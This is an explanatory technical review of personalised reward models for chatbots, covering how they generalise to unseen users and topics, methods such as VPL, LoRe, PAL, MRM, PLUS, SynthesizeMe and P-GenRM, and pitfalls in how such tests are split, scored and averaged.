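# How well personalised reward models generalise to unseen users and conversation topics

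## What a personalised reward model is and what it must generalise to

A personalised reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses a particular person would prefer. Developers of large language models commonly train their chatbots using a reward model, which scores each response for how much people would like it. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every reader. A personalised one also uses information about the reader, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another. Chatbots have far more users than any training set can cover, and those users keep bringing up new subjects. A personalised reward model is therefore useful mostly to the extent that it can predict preferences for people and topics that were not in its training data.

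### From choices to scores

Suppose two users, Ruth and Omar, both ask a chatbot how to repot a houseplant. Response A is three sentences long. Response B fills a page and gives the reason for each step. Ruth picks A and Omar picks B. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one the user preferred.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a large collection of such pairs to train a chatbot. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into two phases. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot until its responses earn high scores. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for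 Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model can also be used after the chatbot is trained. For instance, the chatbot can write several candidate responses and the system can return the one with the highest score.

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the reward of response A, then

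p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so the formula allows for people who choose inconsistently. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as minimising log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), summed over all the pairs.

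### Two readers who disagree

Suppose we fit one shared reward to both Ruth and Omar, and let d = r(A) − r(B). Ruth's choice adds log(1 + e^(−d)) to the training loss, which pushes d up. Omar's adds log(1 + e^d), which pushes d down. The sum is smallest at d = 0, where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen by either reader. More data of the same kind does not help. With ten thousand people like Ruth and ten thousand like Omar, d is still zero, and the fitted reward is the same as if every reader were indifferent between A and B. Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same conflict between users who want detail and users who want brevity.

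If the camps are unequal, the reward favours the larger one's preference. For example, if 70% of users agree with Ruth, the best fit is σ(d) = 0.7, or d ≈ 0.85, and a chatbot that maximises this reward will write short answers for everybody, including Omar.

The remedy is to let the reward depend on the user. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the user-conditioned form of the model:

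p(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)).

Here z is the user representation, whatever the model holds about the person: a vector, a set of weights, past examples or a written summary. A reward gap of 3 for Ruth and −3 for Omar means a 95% chance that she prefers response A and a 5% chance that he does, which fits both sets of labels. The representation affects predictions only if it changes the gap between the two responses. If z raised all of Omar's rewards by the same amount, the increase would cancel in the subtraction and the predictions for him would be the same as everyone else's.

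Personalisation doesn't help where Ruth and Omar agree, for example because one response recommends watering the plant with bleach. *CoPL* (2025) tested a shared reward model on simulated users in two preference groups. The model picked the right response in 74.5% of the pairs that both groups labelled alike, but in only 49.9% of contested pairs, which the groups labelled differently, and this is no better than chance. The share of contested pairs also limits how much personalisation can improve overall accuracy. If two equal groups disagree on a fifth of all pairs, a shared model that got everything else right would reach 90%, so even a perfect personalised model could add only ten points.

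Complaints about the shared reward often come under the heading of pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and perspectives. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that RLHF fits models to an "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise. They describe three things that a pluralistic model might do instead:

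- present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism);
- follow a particular perspective or value faithfully when someone asks for it (steerable pluralism);
- give each answer as often as a chosen population would give it (distributional pluralism).

Fitting a chatbot to one person looks most like steering. Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important application of steering, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly classifies personalised reward models as steering. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) instead treats personalisation as a neighbouring field, because accurate predictions for an individual do not show that a system covers the views of a population. That seems right, since a chatbot could give every user the answer they like and never show anyone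 a second point of view.

### Four tests with one name

Researchers say that a personalised reward model generalises when it passes any of several rather different tests. Suppose the training data contains choices about gardening by Ruth, Omar and many other people. The model might then face any of these cases:

- Ruth starts another conversation about gardening. She is a seen user, meaning that her data helped to train the model, and only the prompt and the responses are new.
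- Ruth asks about her mortgage. She is still a seen user, but the topic is new.
- Greta arrives. She is an unseen user, with no data in the training set, but she likes short answers just as Ruth does.
- Tomasz arrives. He is also an unseen user, and length leaves him cold. He wants a source for every claim, and nobody in the training data chose on that basis.

Ruth's second gardening question is the easiest case for the model, because it can use a representation that it fitted to her during training. The model doesn't need to generalise from one person to another, so z could be an arbitrary user number.

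The mortgage question adds the assumption that Ruth's taste stays the same from one subject to the next. She may want brief answers about plants and full detail about a loan. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) gives a similar example of a student who wants a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a computation. A prediction may therefore be wrong because the model tied Ruth's taste too closely to gardening or because her taste really is different for mortgages, and an accuracy score does not distinguish the two causes.

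Data from real people often doesn't separate new conversations from new topics. Nam and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries held with various chatbots. They trained on participants' earlier conversations and tested predictions on a sixth. They acknowledge that this assumes preferences stay the same across topics. Participants chose their own topics within loose themes, so the sixth conversation could be about an old topic or a new one.

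To predict Greta's preferences, the model must apply what it learned from other people. It can't use a user number, because it has no entry for her. Nam and colleagues raise this difficulty and build z from context, such as a person's past conversations, which a new user can also supply. For a fair test, *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) requires that no user appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise the score partly measures how well a model handles new items from people it already has data on. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) calls the ability to generalise to new users "inter-user generalisation".

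In simulations, the experimenter decides how closely unseen users resemble seen ones. Bose and colleagues, for example, created 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users by drawing all of their tastes from the same probability distribution, so the two groups had similar tastes overall.

A formula from *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) helps explain why Tomasz is a harder case. The reward for a person of type i is θ_i · φ(x, y), where φ lists features of prompt x and response y that are the same for everyone, and θ_i holds that type's weights on them. Greta needs only the right weights, which the model can estimate from her choices, but Tomasz also needs φ to include a feature for whether a response cites its sources. Without one, no set of weights will fit him, however many examples he provides.

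Many people would fall between Greta and Tomasz, with familiar tastes in an unfamiliar combination. Puech and colleagues' benchmark, TutorDuel, covers much of this range. A language model plays students with written profiles and chooses between answers in six teaching styles. One group has 350 students, each with a different combination of seven traits, including answer length and tone. Another group adds personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists. The program under test learns from the choices and decides which two styles to show next. It scores 0 if it does no better than random picks and 100 if it always shows the student's two best styles.

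The program scored 54 on new topics with the student profiles used in development, and between 44 and 48 on the same topics with new students. New students and new topics together seem to lower the score more than new topics alone, though the comparison is loose. The program began every run without any stored choices, so the development students were familiar only in that its designers had tuned it on their profiles.

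It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is of a new kind. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on simulated users who prefer to read about either cats or dogs, then tested them on users who prefer birds or rabbits. They describe this as a test of new users with novel preferences. The animals are new, but the rule that a person favours one animal over another is the same as in training, and a model that had learned this rule would need nothing else. Tomasz is further from the training data than these test users are.

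Puech and colleagues test the opposite extreme in two controls. In one, they shuffle the labels of the teaching styles separately for each student, so one student's preference for a style may correspond to another student's preference for a different style. In the other, a numerical simulation, users share no structure at all. The best possible result in such a population is to do no worse than learning each person from scratch, and the program came within one percent of that in both controls. In the simulation, it did so only with a check that allows the use of other people's data only while those data improve predictions. Without the check, other people's data made the program's choices for a new user worse, and its shortfall from the best available choices was 13% larger than if it had learned each user alone.

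A good result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about the others. Nam and colleagues' proposed model did better than a shared reward model on new conversations with PRISM participants from its training data, but worse on new participants.

### What a new user supplies

In most published tests, an unseen user first supplies an adaptation set, a few labelled choices that the model may use before it faces the test pairs. Bose and colleagues measure what they call unseen accuracy after this step. Their PRISM test allows about four examples per person, *PerSPL* (2026) allows 12 pairs from each unseen user, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 in a test on summaries of Reddit posts. Ryan and colleagues put the typical number between 5 and 15. If Greta has picked the shorter response four times out of four, the model has some grounds for treating her like Ruth, though the shorter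 responses may also have been more accurate.

Suppose instead that Greta supplies nothing. The model then has to average over the people she might be:

p(A preferred to B) = average over z of σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)).

With equal numbers of Ruths and Omars this comes to 50%, the same as with the shared reward. More generally, when only the prompt and the two responses are available, the best guess is the response that most people who might send that prompt would choose. An unpersonalised baseline, a reward model fitted to the same data without regard to who the user is, can learn this just as well. A personalised model therefore cannot do better than an ideal version of that baseline on a newcomer's first question. It can do better only as it receives evidence about the person. The program that Puech and colleagues tested works in a similar way. Once it has enough earlier students to learn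 from, it starts each new student from an estimate of how tastes vary among them and revises that estimate after every choice.

A user without an adaptation set may still have left other kinds of evidence, such as a long history with a service, even if they have never compared two responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that each prompt in LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, comes from a different person who has a history but no preference labels. Methods that fit a user from labelled pairs cannot run on such data.

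Nam and colleagues replaced the labelled pairs with unlabelled past conversations for simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty, and their model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%. But these conversations contained only responses that the simulated user had preferred. An ordinary chat log is less informative because it also includes responses that the user did not much like.

A new user could also fill in a questionnaire before making any choices. They could answer the same questions as PRISM participants, who rated how much they care about factuality, creativity and several other qualities in a chatbot.

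## How reward models adapt to a person they were not trained on

Suppose Greta has compared five pairs of responses. A reward model trained on her choices alone would be nearly useless. Bose and colleagues describe each response with 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. A model with a separate weight for each number can reproduce almost any five choices, even ones made by coin flip, so fitting Greta's five perfectly would help very little in predicting her sixth. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, put the usual requirement at thousands of labelled pairs per user.

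Methods for new users therefore train most of the model on other people's data and base only a small part on Greta's choices. That part can be a vector that a network computes from her pairs, a few weights that an optimiser fits to them, or a description of her in plain English.

### Computing a representation in one pass

One approach is to train a network to predict unknown preferences directly from known ones. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) did this in *Group Preference Optimization*, mainly for groups of people. They used opinion surveys of 22 demographic groups in the US and of people in 14 countries to predict what share of a group would pick each answer to a question.

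The method, called GPO, adds a separate transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) alongside the chatbot. The chatbot's language model converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the content of the text. Each round of training picks a group at random and randomly splits its data into two sets. The transformer receives one set of answers with their preference scores and the other with zeros in place of the scores, then predicts the missing scores. The scored set can contain anything from one example to all but one, so the transformer trains on short histories as well as long ones.

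For a new group, GPO takes the group's known answers as scored examples and makes its predictions from them, without changing any of the network's weights. Zhao and colleagues also left out the position markers that transformers normally use, so the order of the examples makes no difference. The same method works for one person's preference pairs, and later papers use GPO this way as a personalised baseline to compare their own methods against.

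Poddar and colleagues compress the examples further, into a single vector. In their method, variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network processes all of a user's labelled pairs together and outputs a normal distribution over possible values of the user representation z. A second network takes a value drawn from that distribution, along with the embedding of a new response, and computes the reward. Training maximises

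E[log p(label | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation is over values of z drawn from q, the encoder's distribution for this user, and it is high when those values predict the user's choices well. The KL term measures how far q is from p(z), a fixed prior shared by all users. Moving q away from the prior lowers the total unless the predictions improve enough to compensate. If Greta's pairs contain no information about her, q should stay wide and close to the prior.

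The width of q also helps choose which questions to ask. Poddar and colleagues select the pairs whose labels would give the most information about z. On simulated robot tasks, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. They suggest using the technique with language models but did not test it on them. In their language experiments, the encoder received one to four answers per simulated user on a dataset about pets, and two to eight on a dataset whose users valued qualities such as helpfulness or honesty.

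GPO and VPL need little compute for a new user because they don't fit anything. But they also have no step that checks the representation against Greta's choices and corrects it. If the encoder has learned only to sort people into broad types, it will assign her to one of them, and more examples may not change that. Bose and colleagues found that the vectors VPL computed for new users barely changed as they added examples. *One Adapts to Any* makes a similar objection to any method that personalises only through the model's input. Both papers propose rival methods, so I would not treat this as settled. However, Poddar and colleagues also report that the encoder is hard to train. With larger numbers of users, they had to repeat every training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the user's other pairs.

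VPL also assumes that a user's answers are free of noise. If Greta answers two questions and clicks the wrong button on one, half of the evidence about her preferences is wrong.

### Fitting a handful of weights

Another family of methods comes from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible response, where every entry is the reward that the user assigns to the response. If people's tastes have a lot in common, each row is approximately a weighted sum of a few shared rows, and a new user needs only the right weights. A chatbot has far too many possible responses to list in a table, so Bose and colleagues replace the shared rows with shared functions:

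r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y).

Here φ_1 to φ_K are base reward functions shared by all users, and w_u1 to w_uK are the weights of user u. The method, LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), learns the base functions and the weights of all seen users together. It averages the loss over each person's pairs before summing across people, so that those who labelled the most pairs do not dominate the total. For a new user such as Greta, it freezes the base functions and looks for the weights that make her choices most probable.

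*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design based on geometry. It assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers the responses closest to it. PAL learns K prototype points from all users and places each person's ideal point at a weighted average of them, so a new user again needs only K weights. For someone who has not made any choices yet, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the seen users.

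In a variant called PAL-B, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the ideal answer about gardening can differ from the ideal answer about mortgages. The reward is an inner product between the response and the user's mixture of prototypes:

⟨f(y), Σ_k w_uk g_k(x)⟩ = Σ_k w_uk ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩,

where f and the g_k are networks that all users share. As Bose and colleagues point out, this is the weighted sum above with φ_k(x, y) = ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩.

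LoRe and PAL both require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Every new user is then a blend of existing types, which limits how badly a few misleading choices can distort the result, but also limits who the model can represent. Greta dislikes long answers, but if one base function rewards long answers and none rewards short ones, the model can at most set her weight on length to zero, which treats her as indifferent to length. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, also uses a weighted sum but allows negative weights, and it keeps the weights small by penalising their squares.

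Learning the base functions is the harder part, because the model multiplies them by user weights that are also unknown. Doubling every φ_k and halving every weight leaves all the predictions the same, as do many other combined changes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training both parts from a random start gave very uneven results. They therefore put the recorded choices into a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. They get a starting point from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few shared patterns, and then refine it on the actual likelihood. This works best when several people have judged the same pairs, which they assume is true of their dataset. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so almost no column in a table of their choices would have more than one entry.

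### One update with two weights

With the base functions fixed, fitting Greta's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose K = 2, and that one base function rewards brevity while the other rewards explanation. (Learned base functions come without such labels and need not correspond to anything we have a word for.) Greta starts with a weight of 0.5 on each and compares the two answers about repotting a houseplant:

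| Response | Brevity score | Explanation score | Reward at the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three sentences | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B, a full page | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 |

The reward gap is −0.25, so the model gives A a probability of p = σ(−0.25) = 44%. Greta picks A. Let d be the scores of A minus the scores of B, which is (1.5, −2.0). The loss is −log σ(w · d), and its gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)d. One gradient step with a step size α of 0.5 gives

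w_new = w + α(1 − p)d = (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.56 × (1.5, −2.0) ≈ (0.92, −0.06).

The reward gap is now 1.51, and the model gives A a probability of 82%. The update also affects the model's predictions for other pairs. Suppose Greta later asks about her mortgage and gets two answers, one scoring 1 higher on brevity and 1 lower on explanation. The model would have given the shorter answer a probability of 50% before the update and gives it 73% afterwards.

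The factor 1 − p makes the step larger when the choice is more surprising. If the model had already given A a 95% probability, the step would have been less than a tenth as large. The factor d divides the step among the base functions according to how much the two responses differ on each. The formula does not include Greta's reason for choosing A, which Ryan and colleagues call the problem of preference attribution. If she picked A because B recommended the wrong soil, the update would be exactly the same, and the model would be 73% confident about the mortgage answers because of a remark about soil.

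What happens if we keep taking steps until the fit is as good as possible? With a single choice, or several that all point the same way, the fit never stops improving. Larger weights in the direction of d push the probability of A ever closer to 100%. Each method therefore needs some kind of brake, and the brake largely determines what the model believes about a person who has made one choice:

- PReF's penalty, with a strength of 1, stops the weights at about (0.32, −0.42) and the probability of A at 79%.
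- The constraint in LoRe allows the weights to go all the way to (1, 0). The probability of A is then 82%, and the model treats Greta as a person who cares only about brevity.

Applied literally, the penalty sets all the weights to zero for a user who has not answered anything. The model then predicts that this user is indifferent between any two responses, even if one recommends watering the plant with bleach. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average user instead, which keeps the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

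Unequal reward scales also cause problems when developers later train one chatbot on many users' rewards. Poddar and colleagues had this problem with VPL, so they replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This probability is between 0 and 1 for every user.

Greta's first choice also affects what to ask her next. It gives information about her weights only along the direction (1.5, −2.0), not at right angles to it. PReF finds the direction in which the past answers leave the most uncertainty, which here is (0.8, 0.6), and has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction. Greta would therefore see one response that is both shorter and better explained than the other. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 answers to questions chosen this way are enough to determine a user's weights. A person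 who picks between responses that a chatbot happens to offer will usually provide less information per choice.

Researchers disagree on how much new choices improve the fit in practice. Bose and colleagues found that PAL's user representations, like VPL's, hardly changed with more examples. Chen and colleagues found that PAL's predictions for new users kept improving up to 20 pairs, but their users differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries.

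### Learning where to start

The result of one update depends heavily on the starting weights and on the scale of the base functions. LoRe learns base functions that work well once each seen user's weights have been fitted, but its training does not simulate adapting to a new user. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, includes this adaptation in training. It uses model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting values from which a few training steps greatly improve the model.

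For each seen user, MRM sets aside 10% of the training pairs as if they came from a newcomer. It takes one gradient step on those pairs from the shared starting weights w_0, much as in the example above. Then it measures the loss on the user's other pairs with the updated weights, and changes w_0 and the base functions so as to reduce that loss. In other words, training improves the predictions that the model makes after it has adapted. For a new user, MRM takes the same step on their adaptation set:

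w_u = w_0 − α∇L(w_0; the user's pairs).

A single short step limits overfitting, but it also limits adaptation to an unusual person, whose weights may need to move much further from w_0. Adaptation may be even more limited than the formula suggests. *One Adapts to Any* reports using two base functions, one step per user and the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. On PRISM that rate was 0.001. If the optimiser starts afresh for each user, each of the two weights moves up or down by about 0.001, so a user can end up with only four possible pairs of weights. The differences between these pairs matter only if training has made the base functions' outputs large enough.

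MRM also tries to protect people with uncommon tastes. Training that minimises the average loss can do well by serving the majority, so MRM gives extra weight to users whom the model still predicts badly after the adaptation step. It multiplies each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ),

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users in a training batch from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and a user whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

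A high loss may mean that someone has rare but consistent tastes, or that they click more or less at random, and the formula gives extra weight in both cases. I think the extra weight on random clickers would pull the shared model towards noise. Consistent with this, concentrating on the hardest tenth of users gave worse predictions than concentrating on the hardest half, even for the worst-served people. The learned starting point seems to matter more than the extra weight, since removing the starting point reduced accuracy more.

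In all of these methods, Greta has the same set of weights for every prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) study a model whose weights change with the prompt. The model is a mixture of experts, in which several base reward functions, the experts, each score the response, and a network called a router weights the scores according to the prompt. To adapt the model, they freeze the experts and update only the router, on 5 to 50 examples.

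The update uses the Hedge algorithm. In its textbook form, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the brevity and explanation functions are two experts with equal weights. For the houseplant question, the brevity expert alone gives A an 82% chance and the explanation expert alone gives it 12%. If η is 1 and the loss is the negative log probability, the weights become 0.87 and 0.13 after Greta picks A. Because the router uses the prompt, it can in principle favour brevity for plants and explanation for loans. But if all of Greta's examples are about plants, they don't determine how the router should weight the experts for a question about loans.

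Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different failure, which could also affect LoRe and PAL. If all the base functions rank responses in nearly the same order, changing their weights hardly changes any prediction. They found that ordinary training produces experts that rank responses in much the same way. In one test, the average correlation between the experts' reward gaps was 0.59. It fell to 0.01 after they added training terms that favour using few experts per prompt, using all the experts across prompts, and making the experts disagree. On a dataset of simulated users, updating the router improved the model trained with these terms and made the ordinary version slightly worse. Their larger adaptation test measured how well the model adapted to a quality such as scientific rigour or humour, not to individual users.

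### Describing the person in words

Tomasz wants a source for every claim, and a weighted sum cannot capture this preference if its base functions ignore sources. A written description of him might still work, because a language model can recognise a citation even if no user in the training data cared about citations. The sentence "wants a source for every claim" could therefore be enough to change its predictions.

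The simplest textual method puts Greta's past pairs into the prompt of a language model and asks which of two new responses she would prefer. The list of pairs is the user representation, and nothing needs fitting. Nam and colleagues argue that this makes the reward model harder to train, since it has to identify which parts of a long input are relevant, and that each prediction takes more compute. They found that the method does especially poorly when the topic changes. Five pairs about houseplants, for example, add a lot of text to the prompt but very little that is relevant to mortgages.

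A summary would be shorter, but Nam and colleagues note that a language model not trained to write such summaries often describes what the user talked about and leaves out how the user likes to be answered. Knowing that Greta asks about repotting, for example, doesn't help predict which mortgage answer she will choose.

Ryan and colleagues address this by testing explanations against the user's own choices. Their method, SynthesizeMe, holds back some of the person's pairs for checking and uses the rest as follows:

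1. A language model looks at each pair, reasons about which response the user might prefer and why, and makes a prediction. The method discards the reasoning wherever the prediction is wrong. It repeats this ten times on random selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-back choices.
2. The language model turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
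3. With the persona in its prompt, the language model goes through the pairs again, and the method keeps the past examples that best predict the held-back choices.

The persona and the chosen examples then go into the prompt of the language model that judges new responses. They can also serve as extra input to a reward model that Ryan and colleagues train on many users. All users share the same language model and the same instructions for writing a persona. An automatic procedure tuned these instructions on PRISM users. Adapting to a new user therefore requires many calls to a language model but no training.

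The method's weak point is how it checks explanations. A prediction between two responses is right half the time by luck, so many wrong explanations pass the first filter. The held-back pairs are meant to catch these, but there are very few pairs. Suppose the method holds back three pairs and tries ten sets of worthless explanations. Each set has a one in eight chance of predicting all three choices correctly, so if the sets are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. A vague persona can also pass the check. The paper's example, from a PRISM participant who asked about abortion, describes someone who "values information, empathy, and nuance", which would fit many people.

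Nam and colleagues train the summariser itself. In their method, PLUS (preference learning using summarization), one language model writes a summary z of the user's past conversations, and a reward model scores responses with that summary as part of its input. A summary counts as good if it helps the reward model to predict what the user chose. The summariser's own reward, which it receives once the summary is complete, is

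log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)).

A summary that leads to a reward gap of 3 in the right direction scores −0.05. One that leads to equal rewards for the two responses scores −0.69, and one that leads to a gap of 3 in the wrong direction scores −3.05. Reinforcement learning then makes the summariser more likely to write the kinds of summary that score well.

The reward model and the summariser take turns training, with the reward model learning from the summariser's current summaries. If these summaries begin to include users' preference for short answers, the reward model can learn to use that information, which in turn increases the summariser's reward for including it. Because each model keeps changing the other's task, Nam and colleagues train the summariser with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a model changes in one update.

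PLUS adapts to a new user just by writing a summary, without changing either model. Greta could read the summary and correct a sentence about herself, which she could hardly do with a VPL vector. But the training reward depends only on whether a summary improves predictions, and an untrue summary can do that. A summary also has no equivalent of VPL's spread of possible values, so "Prefers brief answers" looks the same after two choices as after fifty, unless the summariser has learned to express doubt.

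PLUS and SynthesizeMe both produce one description of a person and apply it to every question. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too rigid, because someone may want brevity while driving and more expressive answers in a casual chat. For each question, its model uses a random selection of the user's past choices, along with any preferences the user has stated, to write a persona for the situation. It then derives weighted scoring criteria from the persona and scores each response against them.

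The training has three stages. The model first imitates another language model's assessments, filtered to remove poor ones. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for ranking the chosen response higher and for producing criteria that cover what the user said they wanted. The model does not receive the user's statements at this stage, so it has to infer their preferences from a few past choices. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs of responses and rewards only correct rankings.

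P-GenRM also uses information about other users. Zhang and colleagues cluster the training users by their inferred preferences. When a new user asks a question, the model finds the nearest cluster and the n users in it who are most similar to the new user. It scores each response m times based on the new user's own history and once based on each of the n similar users. The final score is the average of the m scores plus the average of the n scores.

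Repeated scoring reduces the effect of any single bad guess about Greta, and the similar users can fill in what her history lacks. But the model finds those users through the same inferred preferences, which may be wrong. Suppose the scores from her own history average 7 for response A and 6 for response B, while the scores from similar users average 5 and 8. The totals are 12 and 14, so P-GenRM ranks B higher even though A scores higher on her own history. That may be sensible when she has made only two choices, but the formula gives the similar users' scores the same weight after she has made fifty.

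## How a test on new users and topics is set up and scored

Researchers usually test personalised reward models on recorded choices. The model scores both responses in a preference pair, and its prediction counts as correct if the response the user chose gets the higher score. The accuracy depends a lot on which pairs the researchers hold back for testing, how they average the results and which other models they include.

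### Splitting the data

A test on new users has to split the users before splitting their data. *One Adapts to Any* puts half of the users in a seen group and half in an unseen group, then splits each user's data in half. The first half of the seen users' data trains the shared model. For each unseen user, the first half is the adaptation set and the second half is the test set. The procedure runs 20 times with different random groups, in case one split is unusually easy.

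Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate. If they pick whatever works best on the test users, those users have influenced the model, so Ryan and colleagues use a separate group of validation users for these choices. They assign 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing, with a similar mix of people with many and few pairs in each group. For PRISM, that is 280, 65 and 378 people.

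Within Greta's own data, whole conversations should stay together. The prompt for the fourth turn of a conversation normally includes the first three turns, so splitting the conversation puts much of the same text in both the adaptation set and the test set. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) holds out whole turns, which keeps pairs from the same turn together but can still put two turns of one conversation in different sets. *EXACT* (2026) splits the data more loosely. It shuffles each PRISM user's pairs and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing, so pairs that share a prompt can end up in both sets.

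Topics need a separate split because, as Ryan and colleagues point out, PRISM participants often gave several preferences on the same topic. If mortgages are missing only from Greta's adaptation set, the test measures whether her taste carries over from houseplants to mortgages. If they are missing from the shared training data too, the test also measures whether the model can judge mortgage answers at all. Running both versions on seen and unseen users helps separate errors about the user from errors about the topic.

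Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found that topic overlap can account for nearly all of the benefit of a user's history. Their model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six other articles from the user's history. Including this history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the new article's category appeared among the six, and lowered it by 0.7 points when it did not. This task differs from predicting preferences, but the same pattern could be missed in a test that mixes familiar and new topics.

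### How answers leak into the test

Suppose Greta ranks four answers about repotting in the order A, B, C, D. This one ranking yields six preference pairs: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. Now put A–B, B–C and C–D in the adaptation set and the other three in the test set. A model that gives each response a single score and has fitted the adaptation pairs has

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(D).

It must therefore get A–C, A–D and B–D right, so its test accuracy is 100%, even if it has only memorised four texts and would be useless on Greta's next question.

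The six pairs also contain less information than six separate choices. Six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders. Keeping all six pairs in the test set prevents the leak but leaves them dependent on each other. If the model wrongly scores A below the other three, it gets three pairs wrong because of one mistake. Ryan and colleagues use every possible pair from each PRISM turn, except those where the user's ratings were less than 10% apart. The median PRISM user in their benchmark has 22 pairs, but only 14 different prompts and five conversations.

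Responses can also leak between users. If two users judged the same pair of responses, a model trained on one user's choice may have memorised which response tends to win. Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole prompts, along with every response to them, because all the simulated users in their experiments judge the same responses.

A formatting error can reveal the preferred response even when the test's users and topics are new. Eldagla and colleagues found such an error in the published code for LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected ones reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with the error and about 59% without it, which is no better than the pretrained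 reward model that LoRe builds on. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error affected the accuracies in the original paper, so I would not rely on those figures.

### Averaging over users or over pairs

Suppose the test set has 90 pairs from Ruth and 10 from Omar. The model gets 80% of Ruth's pairs right and 40% of Omar's. There are two ways to combine these results:

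- Pooled accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model gets right: (72 + 4) / 100 = 76%.
- User-level accuracy is the average of the two users' accuracies: (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%.

*One Adapts to Any* reports user-level accuracy, while *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which also tests personalised reward models, reports pooled accuracy. Pooled accuracy estimates how likely the model is to be right about the next comparison a service records, and heavy users make most of those comparisons. User-level accuracy estimates how well the model will do for the next person, which is closer to what a claim about new users needs. Its drawback is that a user with ten pairs counts as much as one with ninety, so a few lucky guesses on the ten can change the result.

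An average can also hide users the model serves badly. *One Adapts to Any* therefore reports accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, which is about 38% for its own method on PRISM. However, this figure partly reflects luck. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had 15 independent test pairs. The tenth of users with the lowest scores would still average about 43%, because we picked them for having low scores.

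Romanova and colleagues ran into the same problem when they measured how much each user benefited from having their own history instead of a random person's. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for about half of the total. However, the effect was almost equally concentrated when they randomly reassigned results among users, which removed any real differences between people. With only about five test items per user, the concentration is weak evidence that personalisation matters mainly to a few people.

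### Points and percentages

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 66% is a gain of 6 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right, so the margin above chance grows from 10 points to 16, an increase of 60%. If a paper gives only a percentage, readers have to work out which of these three figures it means.

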